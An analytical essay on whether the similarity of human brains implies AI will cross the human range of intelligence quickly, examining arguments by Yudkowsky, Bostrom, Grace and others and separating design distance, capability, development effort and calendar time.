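# Does a narrow human range of intelligence mean that AI will cross it quickly?

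## The argument from a narrow human range

The argument from a narrow human range is a forecast about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve around the point where it matches people. All humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so, the argument goes, AI will overtake the most capable people very soon after it catches up with the least capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who then worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the argument its best-known images between 2006 and 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to more readers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Most people know it as a picture of a long horizontal line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein close together near the left end and the rest of the line empty.

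Human brains are similar in design. Forecasting how quickly AI will cross the human range also requires facts about effort and time, which the picture doesn't include.

### Mind-design space and the 2008 diagram

The picture is based on the idea of mind-design space, the set of all possible minds, arranged by how similar their designs are. Yudkowsky (2006) described it in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asked readers to imagine a map where a tiny circle holds all humans, a larger but still tiny circle around it holds all biological life, and the remaining space holds every other possible mind. He wrote that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. In the post *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he added that humans form a natural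 class because they share one brain architecture, but "AIs" do not form a natural class.

His reason for drawing the human circle so small comes from genetics. Suppose that a complex organ needs ten genes working together, and that each gene independently occurs in half the population. The chance that any one animal has all ten is one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. Natural selection can hardly build up an organ that works in only one animal in a thousand. Complicated machinery must therefore be close to universal in a species that reproduces sexually, and the remaining variation is comparatively simple. One robin has smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. This is a reasonable argument that people share the same mental machinery, but it leaves open how much their performance can vary, since two robins with the same wings may still fly at different speeds.

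The diagram appears in Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model*, posted on 23 May 2008, which describes two drawings from his lectures. The first shows intelligence as people meet it in everyday life, with the village idiot at one end, Einstein at the other and nothing beyond either. Yudkowsky calls this view parochial, because people deal socially only with other people. In the second, the village idiot and Einstein are at almost the same point, with the chimp and the mouse to their left and a long unlabelled stretch to their right. He puts the two men close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he attributes the difference between them to "engine tweaks". He thinks the gap between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is far larger in what he calls "brain-design-distance".

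The list of organs is weak evidence. A mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the same reasoning would place it right beside Einstein in intelligence. The genetic argument of 2006 provides more of the support, though Yudkowsky does not repeat it in the essay.

Yudkowsky contrasted his diagram with a scale that some academics seemed to have in mind when they talked about transhumanism, the view that technology may carry people past their present biological limits. Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI, had pointed this scale out. It places a mouse, a chimp, a village idiot, an average human and a college professor at equal intervals, with Einstein and a "transhuman" further along. The village idiot and Einstein are at least three intervals apart, so if an AI moved along this scale at a constant pace and took ten years to get from the chimp to the village idiot, it would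 need another thirty years or more to reach Einstein. On Yudkowsky's diagram, the same AI would get from the village idiot to Einstein almost at once.

At the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Yudkowsky that his diagram seemed wrong and that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributes the disagreement to a difference in culture. He says he had grown up on science fiction, so for him the right-hand side of the line belonged to things like a "Jupiter Brain", a mind the size of a planet. He admits that arguing from fiction is a fallacy.

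Yudkowsky does not report what Hofstadter meant by distance. In *Seq Rerun My Childhood Role Model*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought the remark was out of context and traced it to Hofstadter's deep personal respect for human intelligence. Another thought the diagram seriously overstated the distance between humans and other primates, compared with the distance between smart and dumb humans. A simpler explanation for the disagreement may be that the line has no unit. Yudkowsky has a good case if it measures brain architecture, but if it measures what a mind can do in theoretical physics, the village idiot belongs next to the chimp and Hofstadter was right.

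### Two claims from one picture

Some people take the diagram to show that minds far more capable than any human are possible, because the line continues a long way past Einstein. Others take it to show that AI will spend little time at human level, because the human part of the line is short.

The 2008 essay makes the claim about possibility but not the claim about time. In it, Yudkowsky gives no rate of progress, no date, and no account of how an AI would move along the line. He argues against treating Einstein as the far end of intelligence, and closes by advising readers not to limit their ideals to humans who actually existed. He was certainly thinking about speed, since he drew the diagram for lectures on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve itself might do so faster and faster. But *My Childhood Role Model* is the wrong text to cite for the claim that AI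 will cross the human range quickly.

The right source is Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter, which makes the two claims in different places. In the third section, he argues that people underestimate what intelligence can do because the word reminds them of differences between individuals. Those differences are real, and psychologists summarise them in a statistical factor called *g*, but he compares them to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". He writes that the entire range from village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. This compares humans only with what is below them, so it implies nothing about how much room there is above them.

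Yudkowsky discusses speed only in the seventh section, on rates of intelligence increase. He gives several reasons why an AI might seem to leap ahead. It might rewrite its own code, which he likens to a nuclear pile going critical. It might cross some threshold, as the ancestors of modern humans apparently did, or a promising demonstration might attract money for a thousand times more computing power. His last reason is the narrowness of the human range. He pictures an "AI arrow" creeping steadily up the scale of intelligence past mice and chimpanzees, while observers keep calling every AI dumb because none can speak fluently or write a scientific paper. Then the arrow crosses the gap from "infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein" in a month or a similarly short time.

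Two details of that passage tend to drop out when people retell it. The jump is only an apparent one: the arrow never changes speed, and the surprise comes from observers who cannot tell one subhuman level from another. And Yudkowsky says directly afterwards that he does not find this exact scenario plausible, mostly because he does not expect a self-improving AI to advance at a steady creep. So the earliest of these statements of the argument is something like a thought experiment. Even dull, even progress would look like a leap to people with a parochial scale, and he thought real progress would be less even than that. (In 2025 he conceded that he had underestimated the distance between the two men.)

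Bostrom combined the picture with the forecast. In the chapter of *Superintelligence* on how fast an intelligence explosion might go, he asks how hard it will be to lift a machine from human level to well above it. He calls this difficulty recalcitrance, meaning how strongly a system resists improvement per unit of effort. He goes through several situations in which recalcitrance might be low, and ends with the human habit of judging intelligence by human standards. He suggests that this habit will lead people to underrate the improvement of subhuman systems, and so to think AI is harder to improve than it is. On page 70 he quotes Yudkowsky's passage about the arrow and prints a version of the diagram. In the caption he adds that building a machine as smart as a village idiot will almost certainly be harder, and take longer, than improving that machine until it is much smarter than any human.

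Readers of the book have taken different claims from that page. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, cites it only for a claim about size, that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, addresses the claim about time, and her opening paragraph states the reasoning more fully than anything in Yudkowsky or Bostrom. According to this argument, AI development will probably cross the band of human capability "in a blink", since one can move from the least intelligent human to the sharpest by imperceptible changes. Grace rejects the argument, saying that the similarity of two designs implies little about how hard it is to engineer the better one.

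A commenter under Grace's post thought that an argument of this kind shows greatly superhuman intelligence to be physically possible, but has no immediate bearing on whether it will arrive suddenly. Grace replied that she too expected AI far beyond human abilities, but did not see how the similarity of human brains supported even that much. She seems to be right, because how closely humans cluster on the line is independent of how far the line extends beyond them. Humans could be clustered just below a ceiling that no mind can pass, in which case AI might cross the human range quickly and then stop. AI could also take a century to get from village idiot to Einstein even if far greater intelligence is possible.

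### Four quantities

The forecast runs together four things that people ordinarily keep apart.

- Design distance is how much two minds differ in architecture, whatever they can do. Two bicycles from the same production line are close in design even if one has a flat tyre. A bicycle and a lorry are far apart.
- Capability is how well a mind performs on stated tasks. A typist's capability at typing is so many correct words a minute, and nobody needs to look inside the typist to measure it.
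- Development effort is the research, computing power and money that it takes to get a machine from one capability level to another. For a new airliner the equivalent is the engineers' working hours and the company's outlay between the first sketch and a plane that can carry passengers.
- Calendar time is what passes on the clock. A house that needs two thousand hours of labour may go up in three months with a full crew, or in four years if the owner builds it at weekends.

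None of these determines any of the others. The flat tyre example shows that a trivial difference in design can go with a large difference in performance. The house example shows that the same effort can take very different amounts of time, depending on how many people share it.

Anna Salamon raised part of this in a comment on the 2008 essay. She said that a graph of the design effort needed to build a mind might look very different from a graph of what that mind can accomplish. She found it obvious that the step from chimp to human is much larger than the differences among humans in design effort, because the genetic changes behind it took so much longer to evolve. She found this less obvious for accomplishments. Yudkowsky granted that these were different scales but doubted that they would diverge as much as his commenters supposed. He wanted the line to represent whatever in a mind produces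 accomplishments, and he feared that a count of achievements would mostly measure opportunity. An Einstein locked in an asylum would score far below an identical Einstein with a desk and a postal address. That worry is fair, but it leaves the line without a unit, so speed along it can't be measured.

The bottom of the human range must also be defined. Readers in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about who the village idiot was. One took "idiot" in its old clinical sense, a person with a profound intellectual disability, and thought that such a person might well be less capable than an average chimp. Another took the phrase to mean the local simpleton, who would be much cleverer than a gorilla. On the first reading, the human range starts much lower and overlaps with other species. The crossing time, which is the calendar time between the first AI at the bottom of the human range and the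 first at its top, therefore depends on which reading is used.

### The argument in steps

With the four quantities apart, the argument for a quick crossing looks like this:

1. Human designs lie close together in mind-design space.
2. So human capabilities span only a short stretch of the whole capability scale.
3. So it takes little development effort to get a machine from the bottom of that stretch to the top.
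4. Progress is no slower inside the stretch than elsewhere.
5. So the crossing time is short.

Yudkowsky states the first step explicitly in both his chapter and his essay, and it has the best support of the five. He also states the second, in the remark about the small dot between amoeba and human, but he leaves out the inference from the first to the second. In the essay he calls his line a "scale of intelligence" and then defends the spacing on it by pointing to brain designs, as if a short distance in design had to be a short distance in capability. Hofstadter objects to exactly this inference.

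Yudkowsky never states the third step. In the passage about the arrow, he goes from a tiny gap to a period of about a month without mentioning how much work it takes to cross the gap. Bostrom states the step in his caption and in his remarks on recalcitrance, but the caption only compares the work needed to reach the village idiot's level with the work needed for the rest. Someone could agree that the first is larger and still expect the rest to take decades.

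Yudkowsky's image of an arrow that creeps *steadily* implies that progress is no slower among human levels, but a sentence or two later he replaces steady progress with progress that speeds up. Bostrom does not assume a constant pace either. He thinks it quite possible that recalcitrance falls once a machine reaches human parity, and calls it "very unsafe" to assume that the stretch above human level must be the harder one. Both men had other reasons to expect speed, which concern self-improvement and engineering rather than how alike human brains are. Someone who accepts the diagram but rejects those reasons still needs a reason to accept the fourth step.

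Yudkowsky gives the time AI would take to cross the human range as a month, and Grace's summary gives it as a blink. Suppose that AI needed sixty years of steady progress to get from nothing to the village idiot. For AI to reach Einstein in one more month at the same pace, the remaining distance would have to be 1/720 of the distance already covered. Anatomical comparisons cannot establish such a ratio. That would require a numerical scale of capability, which neither Yudkowsky nor Grace offers.

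A quick crossing also does not require a narrow range. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a popular introduction to the subject, uses an invented scale on which rats score 10, chimps 30, the village idiot 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. (The FAQ warns that real IQ does not work like this.) The human range on this scale is 140 points wide, more than twice the distance from zero to the village idiot, so the scale is closer to the academics' picture than to Yudkowsky's. At a constant two points a year, an AI would need seventy years to cross it. But the FAQ also reports that many researchers warn of a point around human level where progress would accelerate rapidly. If the pace rose to 140 points a year there, the AI would cross the same range in one year.

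### Why the crossing time matters

During the crossing time, people could study AI of roughly human ability, and get used to it, before they have to deal with AI more capable than any of them. These systems would be good enough to hold jobs and to show how they behave when given responsibility, and some people could still check their work. If the crossing were very short, AI would not spend years being what Grace describes as "employable but cognitively limited, or proficient but not promotion material".

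Bostrom sorts the possibilities by how much people could do during the takeoff, his term for the period from when a machine matches a representative adult to when one far exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. The takeoff starts and ends later than the crossing time. If it lasts decades or centuries, people can try different approaches in turn, train new experts and negotiate treaties. If it lasts months or years, they can respond but have little time to analyse the situation or build new institutions. If it lasts minutes, hours or days, the outcome depends entirely on preparations they made beforehand.

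A narrow human range would put those preparations at risk if Yudkowsky is right about how people judge subhuman machines. Observers who class every AI below the village idiot as simply dumb will see no cause for concern during the long approach to human level. They would start to take AI seriously only when it reached that level, and would then have only as long as AI took to cross the human range.

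## Similar designs and the effort of building them

Human brains may well be as alike as Yudkowsky thinks. To conclude from this that AI will cross the human range quickly, one has to infer that minds of similar design are also close in capability, and that engineers would need little effort to raise a machine from the weaker mind's level to the stronger one's. Neither inference is safe in general, but both can hold in particular circumstances, and AI developers might find themselves in those circumstances.

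### A region is not an interval

Yudkowsky pictured the closeness of human minds in two ways. On his map of mind-design space they fill a tiny circle, and on the 2008 diagram they fill a short stretch of a line. An AI moving along the line from below the human stretch to above it must pass through that stretch, however short it is, but an AI moving through mind-design space can miss the human circle entirely, and a smaller circle is easier to miss.

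The more dimensions along which minds can differ, the more easily AI development can miss the region of human designs. Suppose that this region is a ball, and that AI development starts ten radii from its centre and moves in a straight line in a random direction. The chance of hitting the ball is about 1 in 31 in two dimensions, about 1 in 400 in three, and less than 1 in seven billion in ten. Minds surely differ in more than ten ways. Developers don't choose directions at random, though. They train AI on human writing and test it on human exams, which probably makes its behaviour more like that of people. But AI need not have a humanlike design at any stage, and the small size of the human region is, if anything, a reason to expect that it won't.

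"Passing through human level" has a meaning only if minds are ranked by capability. A ranking gives each mind a number, and human level covers every possible mind whose number lies between the lowest human's and the highest human's. This set differs from the tiny circle because it includes machines with nothing like a brain. An AI whose score rises gradually from below the human range to above it has to pass through the range, whatever its design.

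How wide is that range? The size of the circle doesn't settle it. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be the design distance between two minds, and let *c*(*x*) be the capability of a mind. Minds that are close in design are sure to be close in capability if there is some modest constant *K* such that, for every pair of minds,

|*c*(*x*) − *c*(*y*)| ≤ *K* × *d*(*x*, *y*).

*K* limits how steeply capability can change as design changes. If *K* is 2 and no two humans are more than 1 unit apart in design, human scores span at most 2 points. Without such a limit, they could span any number of points. Yudkowsky's list of shared organs in *My Childhood Role Model* is about *d*. To reach a conclusion about capability, he also needs *K* to be low, and he gives no reason to think it is.

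### Strange intelligence and the case for a ranking

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, doubt that a suitable ranking exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are many goals and environments. A server running a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) is useless in a desert with no power supply, and people do badly in the deep sea.

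To reduce intelligence to one number, someone has to sort cognition into types of task, score a mind on each type and decide how much each one counts. If one model does this and gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different figure. For example, making out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, and vision is a large part of most people's mental life, but there is no obvious way to weigh seeing well against solving verbal puzzles. IQ tests don't provide one. Language models can already score above the human average on them, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not accept this as proof of human-level general intelligence, because a test that tracks wider abilities in humans doesn't necessarily track them in a machine.

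They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence", and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Even in its best subjects, a strange intelligence makes errors that few humans would make. They also distinguish acting like a human from having the same internal mechanisms, which is close to the difference between capability and design. They draw partly on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls such lopsided AIs "savant" systems. She warns that people who expect an AI that acts just like a person to arrive before superintelligence may be caught off guard.

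Some of this does little to weaken the narrow-range argument. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare progress to climbing a mountain. Every hiker who reaches the summit has passed the three-quarter mark, though not all by the same path. Similarly, if there is a scale of intelligence, an AI could go from below human level to above it without ever having a humanlike mix of skills. Yudkowsky could accept that, since his forecast was about how capable AI would be. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. If they are right, the claim that AI will cross the human range in a month is not definite until someone names the tasks.

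The best case for ranking minds anyway starts from the fact that people have to. An employer choosing between a clerk and a program has tasks in mind and some idea of which ones matter. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on how alien language models may be, points to a tradition of defining intelligence in ways that let a machine be radically non-human and still be compared with people in reasoning, planning or learning. *The range of human intelligence*, published by AI Impacts, the research project that also published Grace's post, acknowledges that nobody has a measure that makes sense across all possible minds. It falls back on the "intuitive spectrum" that people have in mind when they talk about animal or superhuman intelligence.

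A firmer defence is that a mind that does at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. An AI that is worse than the weakest human at everything is below the human range on both Model X and Model Y, and an AI that is better than the best human at everything is above it on both. The choice of weights matters only in between, but it can matter a lot there. Suppose that AI crossed the human range in translation between 2015 and 2025, and in plumbing between 2030 and 2040. The crossing takes ten years if we count only one of the two trades, but twenty-five if we count from when AI reaches the bottom of the range in either trade until it reaches the top in both.

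Chilson and Schwitzgebel would probably reply that AI may never beat people at everything, because they think humans will likely keep some strengths for as long as human and AI architectures differ. If crossing the human range means beating people at every task, the crossing might never end. This seems a good reason for forecasters to specify which tasks they mean, but not to give up ranking altogether. People who expect a quick crossing need a ranking to define the range being crossed.

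### One faulty line

Even if there is an agreed scale of capability, design distance can be a bad predictor of a computer program's position on it. Suppose one line of a million-line navigation program works out which way to turn. Changing a plus to a minus in that line would make the program send every driver the wrong way, even though all the other lines stayed the same. *K* would therefore have to be enormous for programs.

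*Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, a forum post responding to AI Impacts, applies the same idea to a hypothetical set of a hundred identical widget-making machines. If a different part is broken in each, some machines stop, others slow down or fail now and then, and a few work as before because the part didn't matter. Their output then ranges from nothing to normal, although their designs are still nearly identical.

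Very different designs can also perform about equally well. Older chess programs searched every possible sequence of moves to a certain depth, while strong human players rely on experience to ignore almost all of those sequences. Yet for some years the best programs and the best people were well matched. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander (2017) found it mysterious that such different methods so often work about equally well. Alexander, who also wrote the *Superintelligence FAQ*, says he had found Yudkowsky's argument really convincing until he saw Grace's evidence.

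AI Impacts lists several signs that people with similar brains don't perform similarly. A 1957 study of scientists found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile in about a quarter of the time that mediocre runners need, even though their legs have the same basic design. AI Impacts says it isn't clear how much of the gaps in mental work comes from general ability, and how much from learning or non-cognitive skills.

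*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* partly defends Yudkowsky against that last doubt. It argues that people differ hugely in competence but much less in their ability to learn. Magnus Carlsen, for years the world's leading chess player, has practised for several hours a day since he was five, so his advantage over someone who never plays is little evidence of how their brains compare. A test of whether humans are close together should compare people with equal practice. The post makes the testable prediction that people with the same background knowledge and motivation should learn new tasks at roughly the same rate.

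This may be right about people, though the post offers more impressions than measurements. It also grants that some people can't learn calculus however hard they try, and attributes this to a "broken part". The argument is harder to apply to AI, because AI systems can become highly competent despite learning inefficiently. By the post's own figures, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, took a hundred million games to reach his level, about two thousand times the 50,000 or so that Lee had played. It still overtook the best human players. If the human range is narrow only in learning ability, an AI can cross the whole human range of competence in a game without its learning ability ever reaching the human range.

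### Grace's objection

Grace's objection is about effort, and it applies even if the human range of capability is narrow. She asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look basically the same, though some do a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. The owner is also building a car from scratch, which is still a little slower than the slowest car in the yard. Because such similar cars differ so much in speed, the owner expects that once the home-made car reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be very fast.

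The owner is wrong, because the slow car in the yard may be a rocket car with a broken fuel tank. Nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already gone into it, and a mechanic who knows the design can have it running at full speed in an afternoon. The home-made car also does two miles an hour, but it contains none of that work, and making it as fast as a rocket car might take two centuries. The two cars are equally fast today, but making the home-made one a few hundred miles an hour faster would take far more effort.

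Grace describes this as the difference between a better design, which includes something the other design lacks, and a better instance of the same design, which has fewer things wrong with it. Einstein may have had a better instance of the human brain than the village idiot did. If so, comparing the two shows how much damage a good design can suffer and still work, but not how hard it was to find that design or would be to find a better one.

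Her second argument takes the similarity of human brains to an extreme. People can be impaired to any degree, up to and including death, and the brain of someone who has just died still closely resembles a living one, much more than a chimpanzee's does. AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, since any working program can do more than a dead person can, but nobody took that as a sign that it would soon surpass living people.

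The third argument is the most important because it explains where the differences between people may come from. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations. A small share are harmful, and natural selection slowly removes these because their carriers leave fewer descendants. The number of harmful mutations in the population stabilizes when selection removes them as fast as new ones arise.

A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose each child gets *U* new harmful mutations on average, each mutation reduces a carrier's expected number of children by a fraction *s*, and people carry *n* of them on average. Selection then removes about *s* × *n* mutations per person in each generation. The average stays constant when *s* × *n* = *U*, so *n* = *U*/*s*. If each child gets one new harmful mutation and each mutation reduces the expected number of children by 1%, people carry about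 100. By chance alone, most people would have between 80 and 120. If each mutation lowers a person's score on some test of reasoning by half a point, a person with 80 outscores a person with 120 by 20 points. The figures are invented, but the difficulty of designing a brain does not enter the calculation, so the same spread of abilities would appear whether an engineer would need a week or a millennium to make the next improvement to the human mind.

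Grace notes, however, that the spread in human intelligence would be evidence about effort if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly cleverer human. This seems unlikely because, as AI Impacts argues, breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but adding a random part can't be expected to make it better.

Grace also doesn't claim to know that mutations are the whole explanation. She says the strength of the inference depends on how likely it was, before looking, that mutations alone would produce large differences in intelligence. If that probability is *p*, the chance of seeing large differences among similar brains is at least *p* even if minds are very hard to improve by design, and at most 1 if they are easy to improve. The observation can therefore favour "easy" over "hard" by a factor of at most 1/*p*. If *p* is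 one half, the factor is at most two, which would raise a probability of 50% to at most 67%. Grace thinks *p* shouldn't be very low without more evidence, and on that view the spread of human intelligence should change an open-minded person's estimate only a little.

Alexander usually likes explanations based on harmful mutations, but he thought this one left too much unexplained. It accounts for differences between people, but not for Grace's other finding, that the human range looks wide compared with everything below it, even though the gap between a mouse and an average person seems much larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

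His best attempt at an answer still relies on mutations but gives up the intuition about mice. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimps 20 and Einstein 200. If an undamaged human brain is that far above any other animal's, mutations can lower a person's intelligence a long way before it reaches a chimp's. The average person might score 100 and the village idiot 50. As a very rough check, he compared brain volumes. They ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, and chimps have 275 to 500, so the largest and smallest human brains differed by almost as much as the smallest human brain and a chimp's. He adds that most harmful mutations probably make brains less efficient without making them smaller, in which case volume understates how much people vary.

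He found the idea of so wide a human range shocking, but his only objection was a feeling that it couldn't be true. This doesn't affect Grace's main point, which depends on mutations being a plausible explanation for human differences, however large those differences are. He agrees that they are a plausible explanation.

### Dead brains and good designs

A commenter on Grace's post objected to her example of a dead brain. He said dead brains lack the most important feature of live ones, the movement of electrical impulses. If structure is what counts, he added, a dead brain might be structurally very intelligent, "if only somebody switched it on". Grace agreed that the difference matters. Her point was that similar surface structure isn't enough, since intelligent and unintelligent brains must also differ in important ways that their visible structure doesn't reveal.

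The commenter is right that a dead brain is a poor match for a live one, but accepting this makes the diagram harder to defend. If design distance is measured by gross anatomy alone, dead brains are close to live ones. Once it includes electrical activity, or whatever else makes a brain intelligent, shared organs are no longer enough to show that the village idiot and Einstein are close together. Someone would have to compare the activity in their brains, or the fine wiring that shapes it, and Yudkowsky doesn't attempt this.

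The same commenter's stronger reply was that computers might quickly become better instances of one design, and that a single design might allow a wider range of intelligence than humans show. An AI project could then be like the mechanic with the broken rocket car. Grace doubted this because the best AI at any time is the best that anyone has built, and with so much effort going into the field, it would be odd if people had a good design but only broken, easily fixed copies of it.

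Grace is probably right about breakages. If a fault is easy to find and a lot of money depends on the result, someone will usually have fixed it. But an instance can also fall short because it is too small or has had too little training. Alexander compares intelligence to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent, but anyone with the design can make a bigger one by adding more hydrogen. An AI of that kind could improve a lot without any new ideas. He admitted in 2017 that this didn't fit the AI of the time, since chess programs and self-driving cars still improved only through hard work, but he thought it might fit later AI, once the field had passed some critical point.

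Language models support this reply to some extent, because developers have improved them a great deal by making them larger and training them on more text. That saves research, but development effort also includes computing power and money. A model with a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on a hundred times as much text, needs about ten thousand times as much computing power. Yet the designs of the two models might differ by only a few numbers in a settings file. The design distance is then close to zero, but the effort is enormous, even though the developer had the right design from the start.

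### Similar language models

In a 2025 forum discussion of the diagram, one commenter thought that language models supported it. Most of that year's models had much the same architecture and training, but the strongest, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, had tweaks that weaker models such as Meta's Llama 4 lacked. The commenter compared Llama 4 to the village idiot, GPT-5 to Einstein, and a small model with four billion parameters to the chimp. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's phrase "engine tweaks" fitted this well, and that the economist Robin Hanson would have been surprised in 2008 to learn how similar and unspecialised the models would be.

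This is a fair observation, and it suggests that fairly modest changes can separate a strong AI from a weak one. Grace could accept all of it, because she also thinks that minds of similar design can differ greatly in what they do. She denies only that the similarity shows how much work it takes to get from one to the other. If GPT-5 is far more useful than Llama 4, that is another example of similar designs with very different capabilities.

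But the comparison deserves more weight than this, because models differ for another reason than people do. GPT-5 is stronger than Llama 4 because its developers had better methods, more data or more computing power, not because Llama 4 is a damaged copy of it. Grace's third argument depends on harmful mutations, so it doesn't apply to models, and the gap between two models is evidence about effort. We can estimate that effort from what the developers spent. We can't estimate it from how similar the architectures are, since the same few changes could have taken one lucky afternoon or two years' work by a thousand people.

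The commenter also predicted that the chips, energy and time that went into the best models of 2025 would be enough to build a superintelligence, with only ordinary improvements by human engineers. As a hint of this, the commenter pointed out that developers could by then train a model as good as GPT-4 with far fewer resources than the original had needed a few years earlier. This is evidence that better methods save resources. It is weaker evidence about the effort of reaching a new level for the first time, because a developer who sets out to match GPT-4 already knows that it can be done and has a good idea how.

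### When closeness is evidence

Similarity between two designs is good evidence that turning one into the other will take little effort if the builder already has the better design, or knows how it differs from the current one, and can easily make the change. A garage that has a broken rocket car and its manual is in this position, and so is a company whose new model does badly because of a known mistake in the training code.

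A team with a working computer copy of the village idiot's brain might also benefit from the similarity between human designs. If they had a scan of Einstein's brain as well, they could go through the differences between the two and try them out on their copy. The same list of differences might be useless for an AI with another architecture, because even if it were as capable as the village idiot, its design would not be close to Einstein's.

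Knowing why people differ in intelligence could support a stronger conclusion, and AI Impacts gives examples. If human intelligence were rising quickly because of new improvements to the brain's architecture, such improvements would seem fairly easy to find. If people became much smarter when their brains spent more energy on thinking, one could expect large gains from scaling up machines. But if most of the differences between people came from harmful mutations, engineers would learn almost nothing from those differences.

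Comparing humans with chimpanzees is more promising than comparing humans with each other, because a healthy chimp is not a damaged human. Another commenter under Grace's post guessed that evolution had never pushed mammals strongly towards greater intelligence, so the human brain can't contain much that a chimp's brain lacks. He wouldn't have been surprised if one chimp in 10,000 could match a person with an IQ of 70 on a nonverbal pattern test. Grace agreed that if the evolutionary pressure was small, the distance from the best chimp to the best human should be roughly small too, since that distance seems to come from improvements in the design. She was less sure that the pressure had been small.

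Alexander reached a similar conclusion from the opposite assumption. He supposed that humans are far more intelligent than chimps, and inferred that intelligence must have been easy for evolution to scale up, since it covered the distance so quickly. Either version is a better argument for fast AI progress than the similarity between the village idiot and Einstein. But both concern the whole range from chimp to human, and neither gives a reason to think that the part between the village idiot and Einstein is especially easy to cross.

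## The missing premise that progress is uniform

Suppose Yudkowsky is right that the village idiot and Einstein are close together on some sensible scale of capability. The time AI will take to get from one to the other still depends on how fast it improves between them. A short distance usually takes little time to cross, but it can take a long time if progress stalls partway.

Most people who find the argument convincing probably assume that AI will move through the human range about as fast as it approached it. This uniform-speed premise is a reasonable starting point, but the similarity of human brains does not support it, and it implies a much slower crossing than Yudkowsky's figure of a month.

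### Distance and speed

The speed of progress is the distance on the chosen scale that the best AI covers per year. If AI crosses a human range of width *w* at a constant speed *v*, the crossing time is *w*/*v*. If the speed changes on the way, one can cut the range into many small steps, divide the length of each step by the speed at that point, and add up the results. In the notation of calculus,

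*T* = ∫ d*x* / *v*(*x*),

where *x* is the AI's level, *v*(*x*) is its speed at that level, and the integral runs from the bottom of the human range to the top.

Nobody knows *v*(*x*) in advance, so it helps to compare the human range with the stretch that AI covered before it. The average speed over any stretch is its width divided by the time it took. The time in the range is therefore its width divided by the average speed there, and the same goes for the time below it. Dividing one by the other gives

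time in range / time below = (width of range / width below) × (average speed below / average speed in range).

If human minds are close together on the scale, the first factor on the right is small, but the second can be any positive number.

For example, if the best human is at 100 and the bottom of the human range is at 95, the range is one nineteenth as wide as the stretch below it. If AI took 70 years to get from zero to 95, it would cross the human range in about 3.7 years at the same average speed, about 37 years at a tenth of that speed, and about four months at ten times that speed. The human range is equally narrow in all three cases, but the longest crossing time is a hundred times the shortest.

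A narrow human range doesn't support a forecast of how quickly AI will cross it without an assumption about AI's speed. If progress were uniform, AI would spend a twentieth of its climb from zero to Einstein inside the human range. That could still be several years if the climb is long, which is enough time to hold an election or pass a law. To cross the range in a month, AI would have to progress about 44 times as fast as it did before reaching it.

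The average speed in the range can also mislead, because AI can spend most of its time on a short stretch where it is slow. Suppose it covers four of the five points at ten times its old speed and the last point at a tenth of its old speed. The first four points take under four months, but the last takes more than seven years, so the whole crossing takes about twice as long as it would have at the old speed.

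### Speed that changes smoothly

The speed doesn't have to change abruptly at human level to make a large difference. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from the familiar equation for exponential growth, in which a quantity grows in proportion to its size, as a population of animals does when births outnumber deaths. To allow for increasing or decreasing returns, he explains, economists usually raise the size to some power. For an AI at level *x* this gives

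d*x*/d*t* = *k* × *x*ᵖ.

If *p* is 0, the speed is constant. If *p* is 1, an AI at twice the level improves twice as fast. The table applies the equation to the example above. AI starts at level 1, because from level 0 it would never improve when *p* is 1 or 2, and *k* is chosen for each value of *p* so that AI reaches level 95 after 70 years.

| Power *p* | Effect on speed when AI's level doubles | Time from 95 to 100 |
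|---|---|---|
| −1 | halves | 7.6 years |
| 0 | no change | 3.7 years |
| 1 | doubles | 9 months |
| 2 | quadruples | 2 weeks |

In every row, the human range has the same width, AI takes 70 years to reach it, and nothing special happens at 95. An observer who knew the width and the 70 years could tell which row applied only if they had also recorded AI's progress along the way.

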